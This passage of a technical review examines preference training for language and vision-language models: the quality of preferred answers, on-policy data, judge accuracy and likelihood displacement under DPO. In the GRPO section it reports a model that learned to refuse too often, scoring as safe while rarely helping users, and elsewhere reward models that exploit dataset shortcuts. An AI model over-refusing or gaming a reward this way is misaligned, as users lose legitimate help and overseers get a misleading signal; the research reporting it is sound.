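Much of the disagreement between Pan and Geng comes from what they measured, because preferred answers look more important on a single chat benchmark than in an average over many benchmarks. Pan and colleagues base their conclusion on AlpacaEval 2, which is unusually sensitive to the preferred answers. In the comparison where better preferred answers added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, they added only 3.0 on MMLU, 3.1 on IFEval and 0.7 on GSM8K. Similarly, in Geng and colleagues' results, switching from pairs with preferred answers from Qwen 1.5B to pairs with preferred answers from Qwen 3B raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.8 to 36.1, but its average over all 11 benchmarks only from 59.3 to 63.4.

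The papers may also cover different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues find that better preferred answers help up to roughly the level of the model being trained, and Pan and colleagues' weaker datasets could lie below that level. Pan and colleagues find little benefit from widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, but their narrowest gaps may already be past the point where Geng and colleagues saw the gains level off. It's hard to be sure because one team scored answers with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o, and the two scales can't be converted.

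Studies disagree about how much a model gains from preferred answers that are better than its own. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that improving the preferred answers keeps helping, at least in chat, while Geng and colleagues find that the gains shrink quickly. Even on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark Pan and colleagues favour, better answers didn't always lead to higher scores. The model trained on the original Tülu data, whose preferred answers are much better, scored 32.8, compared with 36.1 for the model trained on the Qwen 3B pairs. One possible reason is that the trained model would almost never write many of the answers that come from much stronger models.

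The evidence from text-only models thus suggests that the preferred answers do not set a ceiling on the trained model, although poor ones reduce the benefit of preference training. A model can become better than its preferred answers when they differ from the rejected ones in a clear and relevant way. However, when the rejected answers come from the current model, DPO comes close to imitating the preferred answers.

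### Evidence from multimodal models

No published experiment appears to repeat either paper's controlled comparisons on a multimodal model. The closest is in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tests a method called SeVa on LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA answers a question about an image, then answers it again for a distorted version of the image, for example one with random noise added. SeVa treats the first answer as preferred and the second as rejected. No person or stronger model takes part, so the preferred answers are what LLaVA already writes.

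DPO on about 8,000 such pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 30.5 to 37.2 on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended image questions graded by GPT-4. If preferred answers set a ceiling, this training should not have helped. The model also scored higher than the 13-billion-parameter version without DPO, which reached 35.4. Other gains were much smaller. MMBench rose from 64.3 to 65.6 and POPE from 85.9 to 86.7. On GQA, which asks short questions about objects and their relations, the score fell from 62.0 to 60.7, although the 13-billion-parameter version showed no such loss after DPO.

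SeVa also gives some evidence of how much the rejected answers matter. Zhu and colleagues tried six kinds of distortion, always with LLaVA's answer to the original image as the preferred one. MM-Vet scores ranged from 33.7 when they flipped the images to 37.2 with moderate noise, and stronger noise gave 34.6. Rejected answers seem to work best when they are wrong but plausible. The effect is larger than the one Pan and colleagues found for text, but MM-Vet has only about 200 questions, so a difference of 3.5 points is about seven questions.

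SeVa may not be a full test of the ceiling claim. Its questions came from LLaVA's own instruction-tuning data, so LLaVA may have answered them better than it answers new questions. GPT-4 may also give higher scores to a more detailed style, and Zhu and colleagues report more detailed descriptions after training. A stricter test would compare the trained model's answers directly with the preferred ones and include a model trained by SFT on the preferred answers.

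*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) uses a related design for models that read documents as images. The preferred answer is the model's answer when given the text directly, and the rejected answer is its answer when given an image of the same text. The preferred answers can be better than the model's usual answers from images, even though no stronger model is involved.

Multimodal models may differ from text-only ones in how often the two answers in a pair share a mistake. Many open multimodal models use the same CLIP encoder, so a larger and a smaller one may both miss the same small object. In the logistic-regression argument, errors that both teachers share cancel out of $v$, so a pair in which both answers miss the object wouldn't mislead the trained model about it, but couldn't help it learn to detect the object either.

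## Where preferred answers come from and which of them a model can learn

Preferred answers about images usually come from existing instruction data, corrections of the model's answers, the model's own best answers, or a pool of answers from other models. The source determines how good the best answer in the dataset can be and how closely that answer resembles what the model already writes. The resemblance matters because DPO seems to teach a model little about answers it would almost never write, even when those answers are excellent.

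### Four ways to make a pair

The easiest preferred answers to obtain are ones that already exist. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) present a method called POVID. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data and kept the original answers as the preferred ones. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then wrote errors into copies of those answers to make the rejected ones. One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. In the preferred description, one man rows while the other watches the television. The rejected version adds fishing poles that aren't in the picture.

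POVID's preferred answers are only as good as the instruction data they come from. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, point out that ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote most such data from text annotations rather than from the images, which introduces hallucinations. LLaVA has also already trained on these answers, so the only new information is the contrast with a wrong answer. GPT-4V generated the errors in those wrong answers as plausible mistakes, but LLaVA may not make the same ones. Yang and colleagues see this as the method's main weakness, because training on errors from another source does little to suppress the model's own.

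POVID's second training stage partly addresses this. LLaVA is given a noisy copy of the image, and its most likely next words form the rejected answer. For example, after "there are a knife and", noise can make LLaVA favour "fork", which often appears alongside knives, over the plate that is in the picture. When Amirloo and colleagues tried this on the newer LLaVA-1.6, the word-by-word procedure often produced nonsense, which a model would be unlikely to write anyway.

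Yu, Yao and colleagues worked in the opposite direction and asked people to correct a model's answers. For the first RLHF-V dataset, annotators went through 1,400 answers from Muffin, an open multimodal model, and rewrote only the parts that the image didn't support. The finished answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections were about objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Correcting has an advantage over ranking because annotators can add the right answer when the model never gives it. If two answers both misread a clock, for example, choosing the better one still leaves the right time out of the dataset.

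After training, the share of Muffin's image descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench, a test of detailed captions. GPT-4V's rate was 13.6%. The corrections account for only part of the improvement, because Yu, Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on human-labelled visual questions and stopped cropping its training images. The best answer in such a dataset depends on what the annotator notices and what the model originally wrote. Correcting false statements doesn't add details that the model left out, and the score GPT-4 gave Muffin's detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3.

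*RLAIF-V* (2024) takes both the preferred and the rejected answer from the model under training. The model writes several answers to the same question, the method splits them into single claims, and an open multimodal model scores each claim for trustworthiness. After a round of training, the model writes new answers and the process repeats. Both answers are therefore in the model's own style, but the preferred one can't be better than the best candidate. If every candidate mentions a dog that isn't in the image, the preferred answer will contain the same error.

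VLFeedback draws on a wider pool of answers. Amirloo and colleagues describe it as 80,000 questions from nine datasets, with answers from 12 models that GPT-4V graded. The pool can contain answers far better than anything the trained model would write, so the strongest model in it sets the limit on quality. That model is probably GPT-4V, which wrote about 37% of the answers and so graded many of its own. In tests by Yu, Yao and colleagues, human annotators found hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's answers. Silkie, a version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained on VLFeedback, improved only slightly on AMBER. In figures that Yang and colleagues collected, its hallucination rate fell from 31.0% to 29.0% and its coverage rose from 53.2% to 55.8%.

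### Pairs that reveal how they were made

Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from all three. The accuracies below are for reward models based on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V | Accuracy on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
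| VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |

The reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V did much worse than chance on each other's data, probably because the preferred answer is the original in POVID and the edited version in RLHF-V. A reward model can therefore score well on either dataset by detecting edits rather than hallucinations, but the same rule picks the wrong answer on the other dataset. Curci and colleagues found a similar shortcut in text-only data, where formatting revealed which answer was preferred.

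When Amirloo and colleagues used the POVID reward model for reinforcement learning, the trained model's answers collapsed. Training with the VLFeedback reward model was stable but didn't reliably beat plain DPO. DPO uses the same pairs as the reward models, so a model trained with it may learn some of the same shortcuts, although DPO on POVID improved several hallucination scores.

### Why a model barely learns an answer it wouldn't write

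Yang and colleagues argue that the most important property of a preferred answer is whether it is on-policy, which they define as having a probability above some small threshold under the reference model. Corrections by people or stronger models are often off-policy, and the KL penalty makes it hard to raise them to a useful probability.

They also describe how the DPO loss can stop raising the probability of such an answer too early. Suppose a corrected answer has 100 tokens, and the reference model gives each a log-probability of −2, or a probability of about 0.14. Tokens in answers the model would write itself might typically have a log-probability of −0.5, or a probability of 0.61. Training raises the corrected answer to −1.5 per token, a total gain of 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin inside the sigmoid is now 5, even if the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed. The weight on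 the pair has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0007, so training on it has almost stopped. But each token still has a probability of only 0.22, so the model will usually write something else.

Their remedy, OPA-DPO, adds a step before DPO. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 questions, and GPT-4V corrects the answers with as few changes as possible. SFT then makes the model more likely to produce these corrected answers and preferred answers from the RLAIF-V data. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model, and DPO trains it to prefer these answers to its original ones. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. POPE accuracy is measured on the subset whose absent objects often appear alongside the objects in the image.

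| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| DPO without the alignment step | 22.6% | 48.0% | not reported |
| Alignment step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 82.5% |
| Alignment step, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 82.6% |

Yang and colleagues support their explanation by measuring how far training moved the model on 200 heavily corrected answers. The average KL divergence per token from the original model was 0.039 after plain DPO and 0.371 after DPO with prior alignment. Most of this difference comes from the SFT used for alignment, which alone produced a divergence of 0.276. The DPO that followed moved the model only 0.025 from its new starting point. DPO therefore moved the model only slightly in both cases, and the KL figures mainly show that SFT is an effective way to teach corrected answers.

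The hallucination rates don't clearly show that alignment makes DPO itself more effective, either. DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate by 12.1 points without alignment and by 11.6 points after it, so the effects of the two steps were roughly additive. The 13-billion-parameter model's results fit the idea better. Plain DPO lowered its rate by only 4.3 points, from 31.8% to 27.5%, whereas DPO after alignment lowered it by 8.6, from 21.4% to 12.8%. As a control, running SFT on equally accurate answers to other questions before DPO would show whether the gain depends on making these particular answers more likely or just on starting from a better model.

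### Whether off-policy answers can "never" be learned

Yang and colleagues write that a preferred answer with near-zero probability under the reference model can "never" be learned. This is strictly true only for a probability of exactly zero. For small but positive probabilities, the penalty grows slowly. Take an answer that the reference model writes once in a million times. According to the formula for the best model under the RLHF objective, that answer becomes as likely as all the others together once its reward exceeds theirs by

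$$\beta \log 10^6 = 0.1 \times 13.8 = 1.38.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.38 means that a judge prefers the answer in about 80% of comparisons. This condition is not demanding, so the KL penalty doesn't rule such answers out. They are hard to learn because training on a fixed set of pairs stops well short of this optimum, as in the 100-token example.

The experiment also counts against "never", at least as a claim about what training on such pairs can achieve. Plain DPO on largely off-policy preferred answers cut LLaVA's hallucination rate by about a third, from 34.7% to 22.6%. This doesn't show that LLaVA learned the corrected answers, whose probabilities hardly changed during training. The rejected answers were LLaVA's own, so the improvement may have come mostly from making its usual mistakes less likely. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a model trained with DPO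 learns little from an off-policy preferred answer but can still learn from the rejected answer paired with it.

Yang and colleagues say the problem affects only DPO, because PPO trains on answers the model has just written. PPO doesn't waste training on answers the model can't produce, but it also doesn't teach the model to produce them. If the model never writes a correct reading of a blurred sign, the reward model never scores one.

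OPA-DPO also has drawbacks. Coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, so the trained model mentions fewer of the objects in the image. DPO caused all of that fall, since the alignment step alone had raised coverage. The alignment step did lower POPE accuracy, which fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. The share of "yes" answers that were right rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, because the model answered "yes" less often. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a slightly conservative strategy. Saying less explains some of the lower hallucination rate, but a 7% relative fall in coverage is probably too small to explain a two-thirds fall in hallucination.

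### Comparing sources of preferred answers

In an early comparison from 2024, Amirloo and colleagues at Apple trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of several datasets, so that dataset size wouldn't affect the result. The last two rows of the table differ only in the source of the preferred answers. In both, the questions came from LLaVA's instruction data, and GPT-4 made the rejected answers by writing errors into the preferred ones.

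| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judged with the image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| VLFeedback | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 |
| POVID | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 |
| RLHF-V | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 |
| Preferred answers from GPT-4V | 86.8 | 3.02 | 86.8 | 40.1 |
| Preferred answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.5 | 3.01 | 88.6 | 42.2 |

No dataset was best on every benchmark. Training on RLHF-V gave the highest score on MMHal-Bench, where a model grades 96 answers for accuracy and usefulness, but lowered the score on LLaVA-Bench's open-ended questions by almost 9 points. Both the preferred and the rejected answers in RLHF-V are off-policy for LLaVA-1.6, because Muffin and other models wrote the rejected answers and people corrected them to produce the preferred ones.

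In the last two rows, preferred answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B gave slightly better results than those from GPT-4V on three of the four benchmarks and equal results on the fourth. This is more surprising, because GPT-4V was a much stronger model and LLaVA-1.5-7B was weaker even than the model under training. The result fits the idea that a model learns more easily from answers like its own. It also agrees with the text-only evidence that a model can improve without preferred answers better than its own. The differences are small, though, and Amirloo and colleagues used only LLaVA-1.5 answers that had been ranked best in their group, so these were good examples of that model's work.

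*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, December 2025) isolates the effect more cleanly. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds. In the first, the preferred answers were reference answers from existing datasets. In the second, the model wrote five new answers to each question, and a classifier chose the one least likely to contain a hallucination as preferred and the one most likely to contain one as rejected. The researchers then repeated the second round, changing only the preferred answers, which they replaced with the reference answers.

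| Preferred answers in the second round | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 48.7% | 50% |
| Reference answers | 24.3% | 48% |
| The model's own answers | 13.7% | 34% |
| The model's own, including questions with no clean or no hallucinated candidate | 19.0% | 65% |

The model's own answers clearly worked better as preferred answers than the reference answers. But training on reference answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which is more evidence that "never" is not literally true. On MMHal-Bench, training on reference answers made almost no difference, so the benefit depends on the kind of question.

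The last row shows the limit of relying on the model's own answers. Yu, Xu and colleagues normally drop a question if all five candidate answers contain hallucinations, or if none does. Keeping those questions nearly doubled the dataset but made the model worse on both benchmarks. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 65%, higher than the original LLaVA's 61%. In text-only experiments by Geng and colleagues, a poor preferred answer could still help if the rejected one was worse. Here, training the model to prefer one hallucinated answer over a worse one may have reinforced the errors they shared. But the unfiltered data also contained pairs in which neither answer had hallucinations, so the experiment can't show which kind of pair made the model worse.

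Yu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that off-policy training leaves the model's most likely hallucinations in place. Suppose the model's most likely next word, $h$, is wrong, and training raises the probability of another word, $z$. They prove that each training step leaves the gap in probability between $h$ and any third word $c$ at least as wide as before. The proof is correct, but two limits make it weaker evidence than the experiment. It doesn't cover $z$ itself, which can still overtake $h$, and it considers only the push towards the preferred answer, leaving out DPO's push away from the rejected one.

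Results from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Yang and colleagues retested POVID and found that it barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER, from 34.7% to 34.3%. Yu, Xu and colleagues report a drop to 28.6% with POVID from the same starting rate. A gap of a few points between methods in separate papers may therefore mean very little. The advantage of on-policy answers is larger than that and appears within a single controlled comparison. On-policy answers may also help a model keep its earlier abilities.

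### The best candidate a judge can recognise

If preferred answers should come from the model itself, the obvious way to improve them is to sample more candidates. With enough attempts, a model will sometimes describe a difficult image correctly. But a judge has to recognise the correct description, so in practice the preferred answer can only be as good as the best candidate the judge can identify.

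Suppose, for example, that a fifth of a model's answers to a set of hard questions are free of hallucination. A judge labels each candidate answer as clean or hallucinated, and is equally accurate on both kinds. The developer picks a candidate labelled clean, or a random one if none is. The table shows the chance that the chosen answer is actually clean.

| Candidates | Perfect judge | 90% accurate | 75% accurate | 50% accurate |
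|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

With a perfect judge, more sampling eventually finds a clean answer almost every time. With a 75% accurate judge, the gains nearly stop after five candidates. If $q$ is the share of clean answers and $a$ is the judge's accuracy, the chance approaches

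$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)(1-a)}.$$

If the judge is 90% accurate, the probability that the answer it chooses is clean is $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69$. Hallucinated candidates are four times as common as clean ones, so even a low error rate lets many of them through. If half the answers were clean, the same judge would choose a clean one 90% of the time. Judge errors therefore do the most damage on questions where the model hallucinates most often, which are also the ones where it most needs better answers.

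Yu, Xu and colleagues drop questions on which no candidate passes. This doesn't raise the limit, because the hallucinated answers that pass remain in the data. Their classifier agreed about 90% of the time with the model that labelled its training data. They also choose the candidate with the lowest predicted risk, which can do better than the simple rule in the calculation if the classifier's confidence is informative.

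Real judges can also do worse than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that a judge's mistakes on different candidates are independent, but a judge that overlooks an invented dog in one answer will probably overlook it in the next. If the judge also favours long or confidently worded answers, sampling more candidates gives it more chances to choose one that is wrong, and the chance of getting a clean answer could fall.

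This limit applies only to the preferred answer. The trained model can still surpass that answer, but training can also amplify any flaw the judge systematically rewards.

### How accurate multimodal judges are

LLaVA-RLHF (2023) shows that even a carefully built judge may not be enough. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from LLaVA and chose the one that better matched the image. The developers trained a reward model on these comparisons and gave it extra facts, such as image captions, so that it could check answers against more than the image.

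In Yu, Yao and colleagues' 2023 tests, LLaVA-RLHF invented objects in 38.1% of its descriptions, compared with 63.0% for the original LLaVA. Later tests against LLaVA-1.5 were much less favourable. Yang and colleagues measured an AMBER hallucination rate of 46.6% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF, compared with 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5, and a POPE accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 84.9%. LLaVA-RLHF did mention slightly more of what was in the image, with coverage of 53.2%. Yu, Xu and colleagues found that it scored 51.4 on the English version of MMBench, compared with 64.4 for LLaVA-1.5. These later tests compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the reward model from other differences in training.

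Judges have improved since then, but they still make enough errors to matter. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, compared reward models on three benchmarks in which the judge must identify the better of two answers. The reward models in the table all have 7 billion parameters. VL-MDR, Chen and colleagues' own model, first predicts which of 21 criteria, such as counting or object location, matter for a question, and then scores the answer on the three most relevant.

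| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 41.2% | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.2% | 67.1% | 82.3% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.5% | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 73.0% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| VL-MDR | 73.1% | 69.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% |

MM-RLHF-Reward is the reward model released with the human-ranked MM-RLHF dataset. It gets 82.3% on the benchmark from the same project but only 50.2% on VL-RewardBench, about the same as guessing. A lot of careful human ranking evidently doesn't guarantee a reward model that works on other data. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy also varies by type of question. On VL-RewardBench, Skywork-VL-Reward was right on 79.8% of the hallucination questions but only 60.9% of the reasoning questions, while LLaVA-Critic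 was right on 38.3% and 59.1% respectively.

More recent figures are in the same range. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies of 76.9% for a 4-billion-parameter judge and 75.0% for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over seven test sets. These averages date from October 2026 and come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly with the table. If such judges were as accurate at labelling single answers as at choosing between two, the 75% column in the sampling calculation would roughly apply to them.

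Benchmarks of this kind contain many difficult pairs, and judges do better on some training data. In Apple's 2024 study, LLaVA-1.6-34B agreed with 91% of the preferences in VLFeedback, 94% in RLHF-V and 99% in POVID. The POVID figure suggests that injected errors are easier to spot than models' natural errors, which may be another reason models learn relatively little from POVID.

The preference labels are also open to dispute. Chen and colleagues pooled about 414,000 pairs from seven datasets, including VLFeedback, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF, and asked three large multimodal models to choose the better answer in each. All three agreed with the original label in only 77.6% of the pairs. The remaining 22.4% aren't all mislabelled, since the models also make mistakes and some pairs are close to ties. But a developer who trains on all the pooled data will be training on many disputed labels.

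### When a more accurate judge doesn't give better answers

Judge accuracy limits the quality of preferred answers, but more accurate judges have not always produced much better models. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to build preference pairs from the same LLaVA-RLHF data, then trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on each set with DPO. On WildVision, a benchmark of user questions about images, the score rose from 54.9 to 67.3 with LLaVA-Critic as the judge and to 68.3 with VL-MDR. The two results differ by only 1 point, although LLaVA-Critic scores 41.2% on VL-RewardBench and VL-MDR scores 73.1%. The gap was wider on the harder LLaVABench-Wilder, where the trained models scored 71.6 and 77.9 respectively.

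One explanation is that VL-RewardBench contains unusually difficult pairs, while most pairs in a training set are easy enough for either judge. Another is that much of DPO's benefit here comes from style, which a judge can reward without being good at checking images.

Reinforcement learning demands more of a judge, because training keeps pushing the model towards answers that score well. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO and tested it on SIUO, which covers risks that arise from combining an image with a text. The share of safe answers rose from 43.7% to 70.7%, but the share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%. Only 9.6% were both safe and effective, down from 40.7%. The model had probably learned to refuse too often, which earned a good safety score without helping the user. The GRPO model was better at identifying preferred answers than the model trained with PrefMind,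 Zou and colleagues' own method, but its own answers were worse on average.

PrefMind tries to train a model directly to improve on the preferred answer. Two copies of the model discuss a pair of answers and decide which one people preferred. If both end up choosing correctly, one copy tries to improve the preferred answer, and the new version is rewarded if the other copy judges it better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.3, while DPO on the same data gave 70.7. With 2 billion parameters, PrefMind reached 59.3 and DPO 60.4, so the method may need a model that can already judge fairly well. Zou and colleagues don't compare the trained models' answers with human-preferred answers on new questions, so these results don't directly test the ceiling claim.

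Developers can avoid some judge errors on questions with a known solution. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, warn that a reward model may give a high score to a fluent but wrong solution of a geometry problem. Their method uses a rule to check answers to questions with a definite solution and a reward model only for open-ended ones. They also penalise wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct one, because reinforcement learning had made the model's answers too brief. With all these changes, a 3-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 16% on mathematics benchmarks and 9.5% across mathematics and general tasks.

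They also tested a substitute for the reward model that takes less compute. It scores an open-ended answer by how similar its text is to a reference answer. An exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, so a better answer can't score higher and can only lose points for being different.

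## How training can lower good answers and ignore the image

Even with accurate pairs and a reliable judge, the DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. It can also fall without the model using the image, because the wording alone often shows which answer is preferred. Either problem could explain why training meant to reduce hallucination sometimes increases it.

### How the preferred answer can lose probability

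The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer changes by +2 and the rejected one by −3, the loss is the same as if they change by −5 and −10. With $\beta = 0.1$, that loss is 0.47, but in the second case the preferred answer is about 150 times less likely than before training.

Pal and colleagues described this failure in text-only models in *Smaug* (2024), and Razin and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that training can reduce the loss just by making the rejected answer less and less likely, whatever happens to the preferred one. In their text-only example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected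 one 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, two possible results of training compare like this:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer raised, rejected unchanged | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Both answers lowered | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.55 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the preferred answer's probability has fallen by three quarters. The preferred answer's log-probability can rise by at most 0.92, because no probability exceeds 1, while the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit.

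That limit matters less for real image descriptions. A description of 100 tokens might start with a log-probability of −60, so it has plenty of room to rise. For long answers, the words the two answers share probably matter more.

For example, the preferred answer might be "a black dog sleeps on a red sofa" and the rejected answer "a black dog sleeps on a blue sofa". The words before the colour have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the loss. Training raises the probability of "red" and lowers that of "blue", as intended. But it also makes "sofa" more likely after "red" and less likely after "blue". This is a problem because the two contexts are almost identical, so the same parameters largely control both probabilities.

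According to the gradient formula in *Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models*, the push on a word's score is proportional to one minus the word's current probability. If "sofa" has a probability of 0.9 after "red" in the preferred answer and 0.8 after "blue" in the rejected one, the downward push (0.2) is twice the upward push (0.1). If the network treated both contexts as identical, training would lower the score of a correct word. The same would happen whenever the model is more certain of the shared word in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, which is plausible when the preferred answer fits the image better.

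Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that this is especially harmful in multimodal models because the shared words often include correct names for what is in the image.

### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities have to add up to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Cho and colleagues note that the preference data contain no information about these other answers. They could be better than the preferred answer or much worse.

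Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, offer a deeper explanation, also for text-only models. The RLHF objective behind DPO penalises drift from the reference model across all possible answers. They prove that an objective penalising drift only on the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss. Under this second objective, moving probability to an absent answer carries no penalty. If some absent answer would earn at least as high a reward as either answer in the pair, the optimal model gives each of the two at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its original probability. The DPO loss alone therefore can't prevent such a drop, though this doesn't prove that training produces one, since the loss also fits the original objective.

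*Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization* suggests that much of the probability goes to the answer that was already the most likely. In an image-captioning experiment, DPO often raised the probability of the most likely next word above 80%, compared with 50–60% for the paper's own method. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25. This is compatible with Cho and colleagues' account, because the most likely answer may not be in the preference pair.

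Huang and colleagues expect the lost probability to move towards phrases that are common in text generally, which could cause hallucinations such as describing a green apple as red. They don't directly measure where the probability goes.

### Ways to protect the preferred answer

Most remedies either reward the model for making the preferred answer likely or push the rejected one down less. The simplest adds the SFT loss on the preferred answers to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues warn that at common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1), the SFT part pushes up the preferred answer's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO part, so training comes close to plain imitation of the preferred answers.

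Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability. With $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the implicit reward of an answer, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-) - \lambda \max(0, -r(y^+))\big).$$

With $\lambda = 5$, changes of +2 and −3 still give a loss of 0.47, but changes of −5 and −10 now give 2.13. Cho and colleagues object that training can still reduce this loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. Their version replaces that probability with a mixture of the current and reference models' probabilities. The mixture can't fall below a fixed fraction of the reference probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability eventually stops reducing the loss. They prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the preferred answer keeps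 at least a set share of its original probability, provided the loss falls at every step.

Pipano and colleagues instead change the measure of drift. They effectively multiply $\beta$ by the ratio of an answer's original probability to its current one. If a preferred answer falls to a tenth of its original probability, its $\beta$ becomes ten times as large, which penalises the fall more heavily. When they trained Llama-3-8B on summaries, their method reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

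### ACPO and the evidence from InternVL3

ACPO brings the idea of a weaker push on the rejected answer to multimodal models. Its loss takes four steps to calculate:

1. Compute the implicit rewards $r(y^+)$ and $r(y^-)$, as in DPO.
2. Set a target gap that grows with the number of tokens in both answers, $\tau = 0.1 \times (|y^+| + |y^-|)$.
3. Find the weight on the rejected answer that would make the gap exactly equal to the target, $\alpha = \frac{r(y^+) - \tau}{r(y^-)}$, and limit it to between 0.3 and 0.95.
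4. Minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - \alpha\, r(y^-)\big)$, treating $\alpha$ as a constant.

Suppose both answers have 50 tokens, so the target is 10. Early in training the rewards might be 2 and −3. The formula gives $\alpha = 2.67$, which is capped at 0.95, so training is almost the same as DPO. Later the rewards might be 4 and −12. Then $\alpha = 0.5$, so training pushes the rejected answer down only half as hard as it pushes the preferred answer up.

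ACPO also goes on raising the preferred answer after DPO would nearly have stopped, because a pair with a smaller gap keeps a larger weight in training. The weighted gap here is 10, whereas the DPO gap would be 16, so the pair's training weight is about 400 times larger than under DPO, although still small.

Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of InternVL3 that had been through SFT but no preference training. The table compares ACPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPO-Shift. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared one to limit overfitting. DPO-Shift uses a fixed adjustment, whereas ACPO's adjustment depends on the pairs. RealWorldQA contains questions about everyday photographs, and OCRBench v2 tests how well models read text in images.

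| Training | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B | RealWorldQA, 14B | OCRBench v2 (English), 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 | 0.690 | 0.456 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 | 0.686 | 0.479 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 | 0.690 | 0.460 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 | 0.700 | 0.467 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 | 0.700 | 0.485 |

DPO made both models worse on POPE, while ACPO made them slightly better than they were before training. On the 14-billion-parameter model, DPO-Shift and IPO came close to ACPO, but on the smaller model only ACPO didn't lower the score. DPO did improve the larger model's text reading, and it raised that model's score on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 0.480 to 0.500, compared with 0.570 for ACPO.

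On MMBench, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.830 whether or not ACPO weakened the push on the rejected answer. Removing the length-based target lowered the score to 0.808. The weaker push therefore seems to reduce hallucination more than it improves general visual ability.

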